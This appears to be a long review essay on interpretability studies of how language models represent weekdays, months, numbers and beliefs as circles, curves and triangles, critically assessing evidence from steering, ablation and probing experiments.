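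Some of these neurons also work more like the Clock algorithm in calendar questions than in plain addition. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting hour mainly through one sum and the offset mainly through the other. In one neuron with period 5, the first sum is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product picks out totals that also leave a remainder of 1. The Clock needs this kind of multiplication, so the language model may use part of the toy algorithm here, but on the number circles rather than the calendar ring.

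### Reading a day and rotating a day

These results seem to conflict with earlier experiments by Engels and colleagues, who changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by moving the representation of a weekday or month around its ring. Those experiments show that the models use the rings, but they don't establish the team's conclusion that the models use them to perform modular addition.

The edit was at the day's own token, where moving Monday to Friday's place on the ring changes which day later layers receive. The model then computes two days from Friday, either by rotating around a ring or by converting Friday to a number first. Its answer changes either way, so the change doesn't show which method it uses.

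The timing supports this explanation. The ring edits lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token. Feucht and colleagues saw the same thing in Llama 3.1 8B, where even replacing the whole activation at the day's token had no effect after about layer 17. The addition happens just afterwards, at a different token. Haim and McNamee found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing the starting month or the offset at its own token worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer at the last token worked in the final third. They found the same two phases for weekdays and clock times. So in all three models, editing the starting value changes an input to the calculation but doesn't show how the model carries it out.

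The ring of answers that Engels and colleagues found at Mistral's last token may represent an answer the model has already computed. In Llama, a ring of answers appears only after the model has computed the total. Nobody has traced the calculation in Mistral, so its ring also leaves open whether the model uses circles to reason about dates.

To show that a model computes dates by rotation, researchers would need to examine the token and layer where it combines the starting date with the offset. The offset would have to act as an angle on the calendar circle. The result would also have to be the same for totals that differ by a full turn, such as 3 and 15 months, but in Llama such totals remain distinct.

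To rotate six days round the week, the model would also have to represent "six" as six-sevenths of a turn. Fu and colleagues found little trace of remainders modulo 7 in the number embeddings they tested. Unlike a toy network trained only on addition modulo 12, a model that has learned ordinary addition can reuse it to add 6 and 8.

The calendar ring can help identify the starting month, but its existence is weak evidence about which calculation, if any, a model performs with it.

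### How strong is the evidence?

Feucht and colleagues caution that they can't assume the mechanism exists in models other than Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't test the model on subtraction, such as finding the month four months before July, or on how far apart two months are.

Goodfire, an interpretability company where several of the researchers work, is more confident in its accompanying blog post, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It writes that "the proof is in the steering" and calls the circles "real computational objects used by the network". In a footnote, it acknowledges that the steering enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, and describes the account as "compelling, but incomplete". The footnote describes the steering evidence better than the main text does. The case for the shared mechanism depends more on the swaps between sums and dates, and on switching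 off the neurons, than on the steering. Goodfire also suggests that the model reuses its addition circuit because it has a limited number of parameters. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the original study, adds support from training. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 36.3% of 1,074 month questions with totals up to 96. Ordinary training on the correct answers to questions with totals up to 24 raised this to 71.9%. It also made the circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 noticeably cleaner, but hardly affected other periods.

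They then trained another copy without using the correct answers, solely to move the starting month and the offset closer to their ideal positions on the number circles at layer 18. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, which suggests that the number circles play some role in answering calendar questions.

But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose by just one point, to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most. Training must therefore have also changed something outside the circles that the researchers targeted. One possibility is the conversion from totals to months, since the original model often has the right total when it gives the wrong month.

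This also limits what we can infer from the discovery about the model's reliability. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a general and reliable addition circuit is a reason to trust the model on new questions, as long as the circuit determines the answer. That condition evidently often fails for long offsets and unfamiliar wordings, so a model can get the month wrong even when it has a good method for adding.

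### Evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of experiments on another model. The nearest studies test parts of the account.

Language models can also reuse one circuit across tasks that don't involve dates. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a circuit in Llama 3.1 70B that compares the current position in a text with a target length. The model uses it for tasks as different as writing a sentence of exactly twelve words and formatting a table. This makes a shared addition circuit more plausible, but it doesn't show that the 70B model adds months the way the 8B model does.

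*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) examined weekday sums in SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters. The model answered 96% of one-step questions correctly, but only 36% of those with two steps in a row. The researchers fitted a linear map that turns the activation for one day's answer into the activation for the next day's. If the days formed a perfect ring and the map were a perfect rotation, applying the map seven times would return every activation to its starting point. The result came fairly close, with a squared error of 12% to 23% of the squared length of a one-day step. But a rotation can fit a model's answers even if the model doesn't use rotation to compute them, and the researchers concluded that such maps only partly capture what affects the model's output and are not its own mechanism.

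Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on nine kinds of cycle, including months, weekdays, musical notes and the columns of a chessboard. The model had to name the item one or two steps forward or back. Seven cycles met the criteria for accuracy and circular arrangement. For each of these, Desai and Pendharkar searched one layer for a small set of neurons sufficient for the task.

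For a typical pair of tasks in Qwen, the two sets shared only about 12% of their combined neurons, whereas Llama's calendar tasks rely on largely the same neurons. Qwen may still share a method across cycles, because a task may have several sufficient sets of neurons and the search finds only one. Only three of the seven sets still met the researchers' standard on new prompts. Shifts of one or two steps may also use different mechanisms from longer ones, since earlier researchers had found that the same attention heads move weekdays, months and numbers to the next item. Desai and Pendharkar didn't test whether Qwen converts the cycles to ordinary numbers.

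Their main experiment transplanted activations between tasks. While Qwen answered a question about one cycle, they switched off the neurons they had found for another cycle, then set those neurons to their activations from a question about that other cycle. If both questions involved the same shift, such as two steps forward, the transplant repaired much of the damage. If the shifts differed, it repaired 65 percentage points less. The rings were present in both cases, so the result depended on the operation that the activations encoded.

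## Do points between the known values mean anything?

Researchers can collect activations for Tuesday and for Wednesday, but English has no name for a day halfway between them. The ring in their plots is a curve they draw through seven averages. The continuous manifold assumption is that the rest of the curve also represents something. A point halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday might stand for midnight, or for being unsure which day is right.

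Whenever steering does more than swap one observed value for another, it assumes that the points between them mean something. Replacing Tuesday's centroid with Friday's uses only points that come from the model, but moving an activation gradually from one to the other also uses points that come from the fitted curve. If the model never produces anything like those points, its output along the way may be meaningless, or may look sensible for reasons unrelated to the ring. Gupta and colleagues therefore call a representation continuous only if intermediate activations occur naturally and affect the output in a way that fits an intermediate value.

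### Drawing the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token after layer 28 of 32. They kept the 64 largest principal components and averaged the activations that shared a correct answer. Then they joined the seven averages with a cubic spline, which is a chain of short curves, one for each gap. Each coordinate of each curve is a cubic, a + bt + ct² + dt³, with coefficients chosen so that the chain passes exactly through every average and neighbouring curves agree in slope and curvature where they meet. For weekdays, the last curve joins the first.

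The data determine only the seven centroids, and the rest of the curve comes from requiring it to be smooth. If the centroids were evenly spaced on a circle, straight lines and a smooth curve could both pass through them exactly, but the lines would put the midpoint between two neighboring days at 90% of the radius, while the curve would put it close to 100%.

### Evidence that the ring is continuous

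Engels and colleagues noted that their weekday and month circles had nothing between neighbouring values. To see whether anything could lie there, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the seven days. "Very early" moved each day towards the previous day, and "very late" towards the next. We would expect this if the angle represented time, but the researchers didn't test whether the shift affects the model's output.

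Wurgaft and colleagues did look at the output. They averaged the model's probabilities for the seven days, plus an eighth category for all other tokens, and fitted a second curve through these averages. To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance:

distance = √(½ × sum over i of (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

The distance is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. For example, an output with all its probability on Tuesday is 0.54 from an even split between Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1 from an output with all its probability on either Wednesday or Friday. The outputs form a ring only because the model usually leaves a little probability on the days next to its answer.

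They then compared distances between values in the activations with distances along the output curve. The table gives the correlations.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. The distance between two values along a curve is the sum of the steps between them, so any two curves that visit the same values in the same order, with fairly even steps, will have nearly proportional distances. The researchers made the weekday comparison before doing any steering, using the seven centroids and 84 points interpolated between them. It shows that activations and outputs have the same order and similar spacing, but it is little evidence about the points in between.

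The steering experiments are better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one centroid to another in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The straight line cuts across the ring. If the days are evenly spaced around the ring, the line's midpoint is only 22% of the radius from the centre, where the activation hardly favours any day.

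Averaged over the four concepts, outputs were about 2.8 times as far from the natural output curve with straight-line steering as with curved steering. The path's shape may be only part of the reason. Curved steering replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, whereas straight-line steering replaced the whole activation.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and using an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and ended on a path that bent similarly to the activation curve. For weekdays, the match with the activation curve had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. They concluded that the two curves reflect one underlying structure.

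### Activation plateaus

The case against continuity starts from an earlier finding by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024). In *Interim research report*, they altered GPT-2's activations at an early layer and measured the effect later in the network. Small changes to a real activation had little effect, and they called the surrounding region where this holds a plateau. They tentatively suggested that the network corrects errors, which would be useful if superposition fills its activations with weak false signals.

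Later work supported the basic pattern. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found stable regions separated by sensitive boundaries. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) described how moving gradually from one input's activation to another's can have little effect for most of the way and a large effect somewhere in the middle. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reported that activations researchers assemble from SAE directions lack the plateaus found around real ones. A plateau may therefore be a sign that the model produces activations of that kind by itself.

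Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this inference isn't secure. A model that works well has to respond the same way to many slightly different inputs, which could produce plateaus without any error correction. These four earlier studies also aren't independent support for the weekday study, because Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all four and supervised the weekday study.

### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues looked for plateaus on the weekday ring. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the activation at the day's name in layer 2, and measured the response at the final full stop in layer 28. When they moved the activation round the ring at a constant speed, the response changed slowly near each day and quickly between days.

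They also measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a table of how much each later coordinate changes for a tiny change in each earlier one. To combine the entries into one number, they took

overall sensitivity = √(sum of the squares of all the entries)

This number had seven minima, one at each day. The minima also extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes, so they don't depend on exactly where the spline runs.

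The next table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between days than at them.

| Model | Changes in any direction | Changes along the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 | 3.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 |

In the two larger models, the effect is strong for movement towards another day but quite weak overall. In GPT-2 XL, it is small along the ring and almost absent elsewhere.

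Part of the pattern comes from the names of the days, whose scores change a lot during this kind of steering. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those names from the output, the pattern became weaker but still had seven peaks. It also appeared in the scores of randomly chosen tokens.

A model's answers could change in steps even if it represented time continuously, because it would still have to call the day "Tuesday" until midnight and "Wednesday" afterwards. To tell whether the ring is discrete or continuous, researchers need to know whether the points between the days represent anything.

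### What might fill the gaps

Points between two days on the ring might represent times of day. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different clock times, and saw the same kind of shift as Engels and colleagues. Early times moved a day towards the previous one, and late times moved it towards the next. But the largest shift was only 6.3 degrees. If position on the ring tracked time continuously through the week, the start and end of each day would be about 22 to 30 degrees from its middle. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving an activation halfway to a neighbouring day also left the model's predicted hour almost unchanged, so the model apparently doesn't use position on the ring to determine the time of day.

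A test by Gupta and colleagues suggests that the arc between two days doesn't represent uncertainty about which day is meant, although the smooth shifts in probability under late steering seem to fit that explanation well. They wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. If the arc represented uncertainty, an even preference should put the activation halfway along it. Instead, activations stayed near the spoke of one day or the other and moved inwards. At an even preference, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence fully favoured one day. A simple mixture of the two days would also be closer to the centre, but midway between the two spokes.

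The result held for percentages, odds and several other wordings. It is least clear for neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together to separate the two groups of activations cleanly. Yet this case matters most for interpreting a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The sentences also describe uncertainty about someone's plans, which may differ from the model's own uncertainty about an answer.

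Wurgaft and colleagues came closer to testing the model's own uncertainty, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it which day falls a certain number of days after a given day, up to twenty, and it became less certain as the number grew. The activations for questions with small, medium and large numbers formed separate circles, stacked into something like a bent cylinder. Here too, greater uncertainty moved activations off the original circle. Steering around a circle still moved the model's answers through the days in order, at least in the three groups with the smallest numbers.

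For the third test, Gupta and colleagues looked for anything in the gaps between days, using the web excerpts in which the surrounding text shifts all seven days together. In the 32,799 excerpts they hadn't used to find the plane of the ring, they saw no sign that context also rotates a day into the space between its neighbours. They recorded these activations at layer 28, so the evidence for discrete days doesn't come only from early layers.

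However, every excerpt ended in a token that named one of the seven days, and other words might occupy the gaps between them. A search that included words such as "weekend", "midnight" and "midweek" would be a fairer test of whether the model uses those gaps.

### Steering early and steering late

The two sets of steering results are compatible because the researchers intervened at different points in the computation. Gupta and colleagues changed the day mentioned in a sentence at layer 2 and let 26 layers process the change before they measured the response. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the answer at layer 28, with only four layers left.

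So close to the output, a change in the activation translates fairly directly into a change in the scores. Suppose that, as the activation moves from Tuesday to Wednesday, the score of "Wednesday" minus the score of "Tuesday" rises steadily from −4 to 4, and that no other token matters. The probability of Wednesday is then

1 / (1 + e^−(difference in scores))

This gives 2% at the start, 12% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway, 88% three quarters of the way and 98% at the end. The answer shifts smoothly even if the model has no concept of a time between the two days and never produces the halfway activation by itself.

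At this stage, a point between two known values means that the model's prediction is split between them. Goodfire's *Manifold steering*, which explains the work by Wurgaft and colleagues for general readers, describes a step along the output curve as moving probability from one weekday to its neighbour. This is useful for controlling the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model represents times between the days.

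After an early intervention, later layers can amplify some differences and suppress others. Gupta and colleagues followed the response from layer 3 to layer 31 and saw the contrast between the days and the gaps grow. The steps therefore develop gradually across the layers and don't appear only when the network outputs a word.

They also repeated both interventions with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the day's name at layer 2 gave a stepwise change, and steering the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth one, so the wording of the prompts doesn't explain the disagreement. This comparison changes both the token and the layer, and their effects would be hard to separate because steering at each position works only in some layers. Steering at the day's name worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22, while steering at the answer's position didn't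 work before layer 18.

The same concern applies to other smooth results. When Bhalla and colleagues steered between centroids, the output changed gradually, which they took as a sign that the model uses their curves. This shows that the activations affect the output, but the output could also change gradually if steering only mixed two known values.

Neither Wurgaft and colleagues nor Engels and colleagues appear to have published a reply to the October 2026 paper. But Gupta and colleagues thank Joshua Engels and Eric Michaud, from the Engels group, and Thomas Fel, from the Wurgaft group, for comments on a draft.

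### Does it matter for steering?

Points between the days may be good enough for steering even if they have no meaning of their own. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested this by steering models towards random points along a weekday spline while the models followed ordinary instructions. Another language model scored the responses on whether they mentioned days naturally, were fluent and followed the instruction, and on how evenly they covered the seven days. The combined score, out of 2, was 1.93 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, 1.73 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B and 1.71 for Llama 3.1 8B.

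Most points on the curve therefore produce sensible text about days. But a response that mentions Tuesday can receive the top score no matter where on the curve its point is, so seven separate states could score as well as a continuous ring.

The exact curve doesn't seem to matter much either. When Appapogu and colleagues left some days out before fitting the spline, the scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. In Llama, they got slightly better results, up to 1.81, without a ring, using random points in a flat region around the average of the days' activations. These results are reassuring for getting a model to talk about days, but less useful for setting a precise intermediate value, such as a moderate level of confidence.

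### Concepts that really are continuous

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be an unusually discrete case, since there are only seven and each has its own name. They haven't applied their tests to a continuous concept such as colour.

Release years are closer to continuous. Modell fitted a curve to thousands of songs, films and books with dates spread over seventy years, which left no large gaps for the fit to fill. Adding points from this curve to the activations of Llama 2-7b moved the model's answers towards the target year, but only in early and middle layers. A direct link between the last few layers and the output could explain the smooth weekday result, but it can't explain this effect.

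But Modell's results are averages over 1,400 works. If the answer for each work jumped at a slightly different point on the curve, the average would still look smooth. Measuring the response to each prompt separately, and the sensitivity along the curve, would show whether years have plateaus too.

The clearest example of meaningful intermediate points comes from outside language models. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car driving in a valley, where the car's position varies continuously. They averaged the activations for about a hundred narrow ranges of position and fitted a curve to the averages. When they moved along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they moved along a straight line between the same end points, the car became blurred or its position ambiguous. The training frames showed cars all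 along the slope, so the points between the averages were close to activations the network had produced for real frames, whereas language models have no comparable training examples between Tuesday and Wednesday.

A test on colours would help to settle what the plateaus mean, because people distinguish and describe many shades between named colours such as red and orange. If a language model had plateaus only at the named colours, they might reflect its vocabulary. If it responded smoothly to the shades in between, the plateaus on the weekday ring would more likely be specific to weekdays than a general feature of how models process curves.

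## Do other shapes found in small networks appear in large ones?

Small networks also arrange features as pentagons and other regular figures, and they can represent beliefs as points in a triangle. Researchers have looked for both arrangements in language models. They have found that a language model can arrange words on a map that appears only in its prompt.

### Why five features form a pentagon

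The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found is one of a sequence of arrangements that appear as features become rarer. When each of the five features is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops the fifth. When each is absent 90% of the time, the network represents all five as a pentagon.

The reason lies in how the network rebuilds a feature after compressing it. If feature i has the direction wᵢ and the strength fᵢ, then

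rebuilt fᵢ = max(0, |wᵢ|² fᵢ + sum over other features j of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal, the sum is interference from other active features, and bᵢ is a constant that the network learns. The network sets negative totals to zero, so negative interference causes no error when a feature is absent. If two features have opposite directions, activating one pushes the other down to −1, which becomes 0, so the pair causes real error only when both are active and cancel each other.

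In the pentagon, features that aren't neighbours overlap by −0.81, so they nearly cancel when both are active. An active feature also produces a weak false signal in its neighbours. A negative bias bᵢ can remove these false signals, but it also weakens real ones. The pentagon is therefore useful only when features are rarely active together. If the five features are independent, two or more are active 26% of the time at 80% sparsity, but only 8% of the time at 90%.

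Because the features are independent, the network gains nothing by placing any two close together, so they spread out evenly. In more dimensions, this even spacing produces triangles and tetrahedrons. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Regular figures like these don't seem to have turned up in language models. As *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* points out, researchers have instead found ordered circles and clusters of related features. (The polytopes that Golechha and colleagues reproduced with nonsense categories are a different matter, since nothing requires them to be regular.)

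### What correlated features do instead

Lucas Prieto and colleagues, who wrote that paper, suspected the problem was that the features were independent, so they replaced them with words from real text. They took chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia and recorded which of the 10,000 most common words each chunk contained, leaving out words like "the". They then trained the same kind of network to compress and rebuild 1.62 million of these lists.

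The formula is the same, but interference can now help. A chunk that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, so if the two directions overlap, an active "December" helps rebuild "Christmas". When December appears without Christmas, the negative constant suppresses the false signal. When all twelve months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel because the months lie on a ring. Symmetry in word co-occurrence predicts this calendar ring, which appears here in a network with the same final step that produced the pentagon.

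Rebuilding the words connected with the Beatles depends on this kind of help. When "Beatles" is the only active word, the network hardly rebuilds it. But in real chunks, the network's reconstruction accounts for more than half of the variation, and the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the test chunks that contained "Beatles".

Weight decay favours this arrangement because it needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference, as in the pentagon, requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If a network keeps only the strongest patterns of co-occurrence, they add up to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000. In the trained networks, related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions. The clusters faded with 800 dimensions but returned with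 added weight decay.

In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues found that the same data can produce different shapes depending on how many dimensions the network has. They made twelve artificial features with calendar-like correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a ring, and with six to ten it arranged them in opposite pairs. With twelve dimensions, the features were perpendicular and did not overlap.

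Networks trained on real text still need filtering, the step that sets negative totals to zero, to recover some words. In a network with 800 dimensions, a weighted sum was enough to recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 also needed filtering. Language models may well contain a similar mixture. But the networks in these experiments only rebuild their input, and nobody has shown that a language model benefits from the overlap between December and Christmas in the same way.

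Prieto and colleagues also distinguish these arrangements from shapes that a network uses to compute. They trained a network to name the direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities and showing each pair only once, so that no two cities were correlated. A probe trained on some of the cities still placed the others on the map, with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the coordinates and replaced everything else in the embeddings with averages, and to 22% when they removed the coordinates instead. For a network trained on modular addition, the corresponding figures were 94% and 3%.

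This suggests checking whether a shape in a language model matches how often the corresponding words appear together in text. A mismatch is more informative than a match. Nearby cities are often mentioned together, so a map of cities would match the statistics whether or not the model computed with the coordinates.

### How a belief becomes a point in a triangle

A hidden Markov model is a source of tokens with a hidden state that changes at every step. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities as tokens arrive. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer trained on such tokens would represent these probabilities in its activations, because the best possible predictions depend on them.

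Their simplest source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden state is its place in this cycle, which we can call "zero", "one" or "random" after the token that comes next. The observer updates like this:

new belief in state j ∝ sum over states i of (old belief in i × chance that i emits this token and moves to j)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees a 1. If the state was "one", it was certain to emit a 1 and then moved to "random", which gives "random" a weight of 1/3. If the state was "random", it had a 1/2 chance of emitting a 1 and then moved to "zero", which gives "zero" a weight of 1/6. The state can't have been "zero". After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the belief is 2/3 "random" and 1/3 "zero".

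| Tokens so far | "Zero" | "One" | "Random" | Place in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Centre |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | On a side, nearer "random" |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Middle of another side |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | The "random" corner |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state. If the triangle has a height of 1, the probability of a state is the point's distance from the side opposite that state's corner. Each new token changes the probabilities, which moves the point.

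In three of the four rows, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, yet the beliefs differ. Of these three, only an observer in the "random" corner knows that the token after next will be a 0. So a network that stored only its next-token predictions would not need to keep these three points apart.

The main test used a noisier source called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. Its possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3's output, then fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to the three probabilities. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

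As with circular probes, a good fit is weak evidence without controls. A map fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers kept the fractal but assigned its points to the wrong inputs, the fitted map placed every activation at the centre of the triangle.

They also tested a source that emits two random bits and then a bit recording whether the two differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about this source's state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the corresponding beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The fit needed activations from all the layers together, which is consistent with the theory, since the final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token.

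This is strong evidence that the shape is present but much weaker evidence about how the network computes it, because any good predictor has to end up with something close to the right beliefs. Dai, Gao and colleagues (*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, 2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a different three-state source and found that it attended mostly to a few recent tokens. Its output weights nearly matched the best weighted sum of the last eight tokens. When older tokens have little effect on the current belief, a network can approximate that belief from a short window like this without updating it step by step.

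### Do language models hold beliefs in this form?

Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English, so most tests on pretrained models use prompts containing data from an artificial source. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers, such as 533, 460, 689, drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely followed the true distribution.

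The activations lay on smooth curves. One curve followed the mean as it rose from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, and another followed the spread as it rose from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Linear probes could tell nine means apart with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse and worse on pairs further along the curve, as expected on a curve that keeps changing direction.

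In another test, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after a thousand numbers. The model's predicted mean caught up quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues interpret the widening as uncertainty about what the numbers represent.

These curves are clearer evidence of an estimate than of a belief. An observer who is sure that the distribution is wide can make nearly the same predictions as one who can't decide between several narrow distributions, but their beliefs would be different points in the triangle. The causal evidence is also limited. Steering along the curve kept the predicted spread closer to 100 than steering in a straight line did, but this comparison used last-layer activations, where a change translates almost directly into scores.

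Dai and colleagues came closer to the original experiment by putting the output of hidden Markov models in the prompt. They tested 12 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 75 sources with four hidden states each. Given enough tokens, the models generally approached the best possible predictions. No single known method matched their predictions across all the sources, but the researchers could use a few directions in the activations to read the quantities that the candidate methods would compute. Changing the activations along those directions in later layers changed the predictions. The same information was readable in earlier layers, but the later computation bypassed it.

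These models can infer something about a hidden source from the prompt, and some of what researchers decode affects the output. But the evidence doesn't establish that the models use the belief update rather than another algorithm.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) provides the main evidence for ordinary text. Levinson grouped the 16,384 directions of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and found 13 groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A triangle can also appear when each direction covers its own patch, so Levinson checked whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the next token better than the best single direction did. Five groups passed, either for points near the corners or for points in the interior, and none of three randomly assembled control groups did.

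The interior matters more, because a mixture of states should differ from any single state there. Two groups passed both tests, but neither was included in the steering experiment, which required corners with recognisable meanings. The only group that passed a prediction test and was also steered seems to track grammatical person (first, second or third). It had the highest steering score, 0.42, but it failed the interior test, and one control group reached 0.36. Levinson calls the results preliminary, which seems right. The work also received funding from Simplex, which employs Shai and a co-author of the original experiment, so it isn't fully independent of that experiment.

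### Maps learned from a prompt

The transformers that Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on the links between points in a large network laid those points out like a map. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found that a language model can do something similar without further training. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then made a list of up to about 1,400 words by repeatedly moving from one word to a random neighbour, and gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B.

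The prompt contains only a sequence of words, each next to the previous one on the grid. Yet when the researchers averaged the activations for each word in layer 26 and ran PCA on the averages, the words formed the grid. They repeated the experiment with pairs of neighbouring words from a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruit, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. Other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results, and *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) later replicated the main finding.

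To measure the layout without a plot, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum over neighbouring words i and j of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. Energy is low when neighbours are close together. The researchers proved that if the words keep the energy as low as possible without collapsing to a point, the first two principal components are the smoothest patterns on the graph. On a ring those are a cosine and a sine. The real components matched these patterns with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 for rings and grids, and about 0.75 for a hexagonal grid.

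When the words were weekdays, the researchers shuffled them into a new circular order. The calendar ring stayed in the first two components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Given enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order, even though the calendar ring was the most visible shape.

### Does the model navigate by the map?

Park and colleagues thought the model used this layout to make its predictions. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming valid neighbours, which suggested that it learned the layout first and used it afterwards. They also moved the last word's activation to another word's position in the first two or three components. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new word 61% of the time with two components and 77% with three, compared with 20% without the edit. On the grid,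 it was 57% with two and 68% with three, compared with 17%. They described the causal link as strong but incomplete.

The edit has the same weakness as moving Monday to Friday's place on the calendar ring. Giving "apple" the position of "sand" may just make later layers treat the current word as "sand". A model that had stored which words followed "sand" would then predict the neighbours of "sand" without using a map.

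Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model continues a random walk by repeating a word that followed the current word earlier. This always gives a valid answer, because every word that followed "apple" on the walk is a neighbour of "apple". An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activation of the word after it. Induction heads then attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word.

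Arditi switched off heads in the same Llama model and got these approximate results on the four-by-four grid:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |

Without the induction heads, the model kept its map and still lost most of its ability to name neighbours.

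The map itself could be a side effect of the previous-token heads. If each word's activation takes in a little of the word before it, then on average it takes in a little of each neighbour. Arditi gave the 16 words random vectors in 4,096 dimensions and applied this mixing once:

new vector for i = old vector for i + average of the old vectors of i's neighbours

The random vectors showed no pattern in PCA, but the mixed ones formed a grid because mixing makes neighbours similar. Where every word has four neighbours, adjacent words have a cosine similarity of about 0.4, words that touch diagonally have about 0.1, and distant words have almost none. The grid then appears in PCA for the reasons Park and colleagues proved.

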